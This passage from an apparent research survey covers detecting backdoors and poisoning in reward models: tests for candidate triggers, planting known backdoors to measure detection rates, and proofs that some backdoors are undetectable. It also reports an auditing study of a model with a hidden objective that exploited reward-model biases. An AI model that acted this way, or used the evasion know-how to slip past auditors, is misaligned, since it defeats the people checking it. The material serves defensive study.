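Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They give two reasons. First, a language model has a nearly endless number of behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. This is mechanically similar to a trigger, but nobody would want to remove it. A search for every input that changes behaviour would therefore return mostly harmless results. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

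Image classifiers have the same problem. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and that antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". They also built a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing any labels. The altered pictures looked plausible, and it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

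Their reply, as noted earlier, is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let g(k) be the average output, on examples with some feature, of models trained on exactly k other examples that have it. The output could be the model's margin in favour of the given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

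A trigger should have high strength because a few poisoned examples are enough to teach it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. That is reasonable for someone who wants a robust model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an attack took place. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 small image models on random halves of one dataset, although their detector uses an approximation.

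Wang and colleagues' search also works without a named harm. One language model proposes features that high-scoring responses seem to share, and others rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers responses with it but a separate language model judge prefers those without it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly generates explanations for a reward model's choices and uses altered responses to filter them. From 50 response pairs, it identified six suspect preferences in RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language.

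These methods still need a judge to supply a standard of what is good, but they avoid having to guess the particular harm beforehand. An auditor looking for a reversal is in much the same position, because trusted preference pairs define the harm as ranking the worse response higher. Hughes and colleagues' objection is stronger when the backdoor is narrow, such as one that favours a single company's products, because general preference pairs might never reveal it.

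### Five tests for a candidate trigger

Once a detector or search produces a candidate trigger, five tests can help show where its effect comes from. They are ordered from least to most work for someone who already has a comparable clean model. The expected results in the table are based on reasoning, because no published study appears to have run all five tests on a reward model.

| Test | Planted trigger | Ordinary bias | Unplanted string found by a search |
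|---|---|---|---|
| Add and remove it on fresh pairs | Rankings change | Rankings change | Rankings change |
| Compare with random strings | Much stronger | Often stronger | Much stronger |
| Try it on a clean model | Little effect | Often a similar effect | Varies |
| Look for it in the training data | Some pairs, mostly with wrong labels | Many pairs, few clearly wrong | Absent, or no pattern |
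| Retrain without the flagged pairs | Effect disappears | Effect mostly remains | Effect may change by chance |

**Adding and removing the candidate.** This test needs pairs that were not used to find the candidate. Suppose an ordinary token flips 10% of rankings, independently from pair to pair. In a scan of 32,000 such tokens on ten pairs each, about 52 would flip at least five rankings by chance. On 100 fresh pairs, each of those 52 would flip about ten rankings.

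Removal is the other half of the test. If real prompts contain the candidate, deleting it should restore the normal ranking, and deleting a different word should not. For a trigger inside a response, the tester can measure the average change in reward, as Wang and colleagues do:

R(A) = average of [r(x, y_with) − r(x, y_without)]

Here the two responses differ only in whether they have feature A. Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies to make it less likely that one model's habits explained the result. They also tightened their significance threshold to allow for the number of features tested. Of the 17 biases that passed this filtering, 10 held up on prompts not used in the search.

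Edited pairs matter because naturally occurring texts differ in many ways besides the trigger. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favor the word "AI" on 1,000 prompts, using responses with similar content written with and without the word. The paper's own reward model scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, while four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the version without it. Yet when the same four scored responses sampled from a chat model, the responses containing "AI" got higher average rewards. Someone who looked only at the sampled responses would have wrongly concluded that all four models reward the word.

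A candidate trigger should be compared with random strings that have the same number of tokens and go in the same place, since longer additions may disrupt a model more. If the candidate is a readable phrase, some of the comparison strings should be ordinary phrases.

A candidate from a vocabulary scan is the strongest of 32,000 tokens, and the strongest of 32,000 harmless tokens would nearly always outrank 199 random strings. Outranking them is therefore weak evidence of a planted trigger, although a harmless string chosen beforehand would do so by luck only once in 200 tries. The size of the gap is more informative than the rank, but even a large gap isn't proof, because unplanted tokens also had strong effects in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark. Testing small edits to the string, as Bhasin and colleagues did, can add some evidence.

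The best comparison is to run the same test on a clean reward model with the same base model and training procedure, trained on similar data from a trusted source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found significant differences in values among ten leading reward models and traced them to the language models they started from. If the clean model has a different base, a reaction that only the suspect model shows could be one of these inherited differences rather than a planted trigger.

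If a clean model reacts to the suspected trigger as strongly as the suspect model does, the effect probably comes from the base model or from preferences that many annotators share. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something in the suspect model's own training, though it could still be accidental. Training several clean models with different random seeds shows how much the effect varies by chance. An auditor who can't train a clean model could try making a substitute with activation-matched fine-tuning.

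The auditor should search the training data for the string and check the labels of the pairs that contain it, which are more informative than the number of pairs. Suppose the string occurs in the prompts of 212 pairs, and a clean reward model normally agrees with 73% of labels. It should agree with about 155 of the 212 labels if they are intact, but only about 57 if someone swapped them all, a difference of 15 standard deviations. Even with 20 pairs, the difference would be more than four standard deviations. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, the auditor should also check whether one person labelled the suspicious pairs.

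The auditing study shows how much easier this search is when the auditor already has a candidate. Marks and colleagues hid documents about the invented biases among 4.5 million training texts, one in every 10,000, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the chat model. Keyword searches for particular biases usually failed, although searching for "Python" with "CamelCase" worked. Searching by meaning did better. One team got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and a search for those words would have found the documents.

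The teams also followed false leads. Two investigated why the model treated the current year as 2025, which had nothing to do with its hidden objective. Some searched for secret messages in the populations and atomic numbers that the model kept adding to its answers. When preparing the data, Marks and colleagues had also mistakenly left a formatting tag in 44 of 70,000 training conversations, and it gave one team a useful clue. A rare string in preference data can likewise be there by mistake rather than planted.

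Internal features can mislead in the same way. In an open copy of the audited model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the invented biases. The same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text in the original Llama model, so its activity alone would be poor evidence that anything had been planted.

**Retraining without the flagged examples** tests whether they caused the reversal. They did if the suspected trigger's reversal rate falls to that of an ordinary word. Rankings change somewhat from one training run to the next, so the control is a model retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead.

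The tester should also check what else changed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a chat model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They prove that no score based only on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend testing the responses a chat model produces when someone optimises it against the repaired reward model, and tracking several biases at once. They studied biases rather than backdoors, but deleting pairs on one topic or from one annotator could also shift a reward model's other preferences.

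If a candidate passes all five tests, the model learned to react to it from particular examples, but the tests don't show that anyone intended this. If a meaningless string appears in pairs from one annotator, and nearly all of those pairs have the wrong label, that is strong circumstantial evidence of an attack. A preference for bold text shared by hundreds of annotators is a bias. In doubtful cases, the developer may never find out whether there was an attack, but can delete the pairs anyway.

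### What a negative result means

A negative result is informative only if the check is likely to detect a backdoor when one is present. Suppose an auditor initially estimates a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the check wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the check detects 90% of backdoors, a negative result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it detects only 20%, a negative result lowers it only to 4.2%.

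The way to measure the detection rate is to plant known backdoors in copies of the model.

1. Choose several triggers of each kind that the check should cover, such as rare words, common phrases and tones.
2. Train copies with each trigger at several poisoning rates, for example 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%.
3. Confirm that each backdoor works by measuring its reversal rate.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the triggers run the full check on every copy, mixed with clean ones.
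5. Report the lowest poisoning rate at which the check reliably found each kind of trigger, with the number found and the number of false alarms.

The number of copies limits what the auditor can claim. Finding 10 backdoors out of 10 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 74%, and finding 20 out of 20 raises this to 86%. Success with one kind of trigger also doesn't show that the check works on another kind. A useful report might state that the check found 10 of 10 single-word triggers at 1% poisoning and 4 of 10 at 0.5%, and that nobody tested it on tones.

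Wang and colleagues tested part of their search in this way, by raising or lowering the scores of responses with certain features, such as an opening "Sure". The search could propose the right feature even when random noise almost hid its effect on the scores. It worked best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many didn't. A rare trigger word probably wouldn't appear in any of the samples, so a negative result from this search is very weak evidence against backdoors like SUDO.

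Planted test cases may be too easy to detect. An auditor without the original data would have to add the backdoor by further fine-tuning, which could leave clearer traces than learning it along with everything else. Marks and colleagues worried that some methods might draw out information about the biases unrealistically easily because their own model had learned it late in training, so they changed the training to make this less likely. Hughes and colleagues found that simple fine-tuned backdoors also changed language models' behaviour without the trigger, moving accuracy on TruthfulQA by between −7.5 and +10 points. A detector that relies on side effects like these could miss a more careful attack.

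An auditor's access to the model matters as much as the method. In the auditing study, the three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it in more than 70 researcher-hours. A negative report from that team would have been wrong, so a report should always state what the auditor had access to.

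### Theoretical limits

Attackers can design backdoors to resist a detector they know about. Even when they don't, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal detection, which assumes nothing about the attacker, is impossible unless the set of possible data values is very small. The set of possible texts is far too large to qualify. They stress that detection can still work in specific settings. A successful detector must rely on some assumption about the attack, whether or not its designers state it.

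Activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network, while Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Using two methods with different assumptions therefore protects against more attacks than using two versions of the same method.

A second limit is computational. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from normally trained ones. In the weaker version of this definition, the algorithm can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while in the stronger version it has a complete description of the model, including every weight. Having the weights would not help an auditor detect a backdoor that meets the stronger definition.

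Some defences guarantee that attacks with fewer than a set number of poisoned examples will fail, without trying to detect them. Khaddaj and colleagues note that these guarantees require the model to do well using only features that occur in many examples. Many useful features in real datasets occur in only a few examples, so extending the guarantees beyond a limited number of poisoned examples reduces accuracy.
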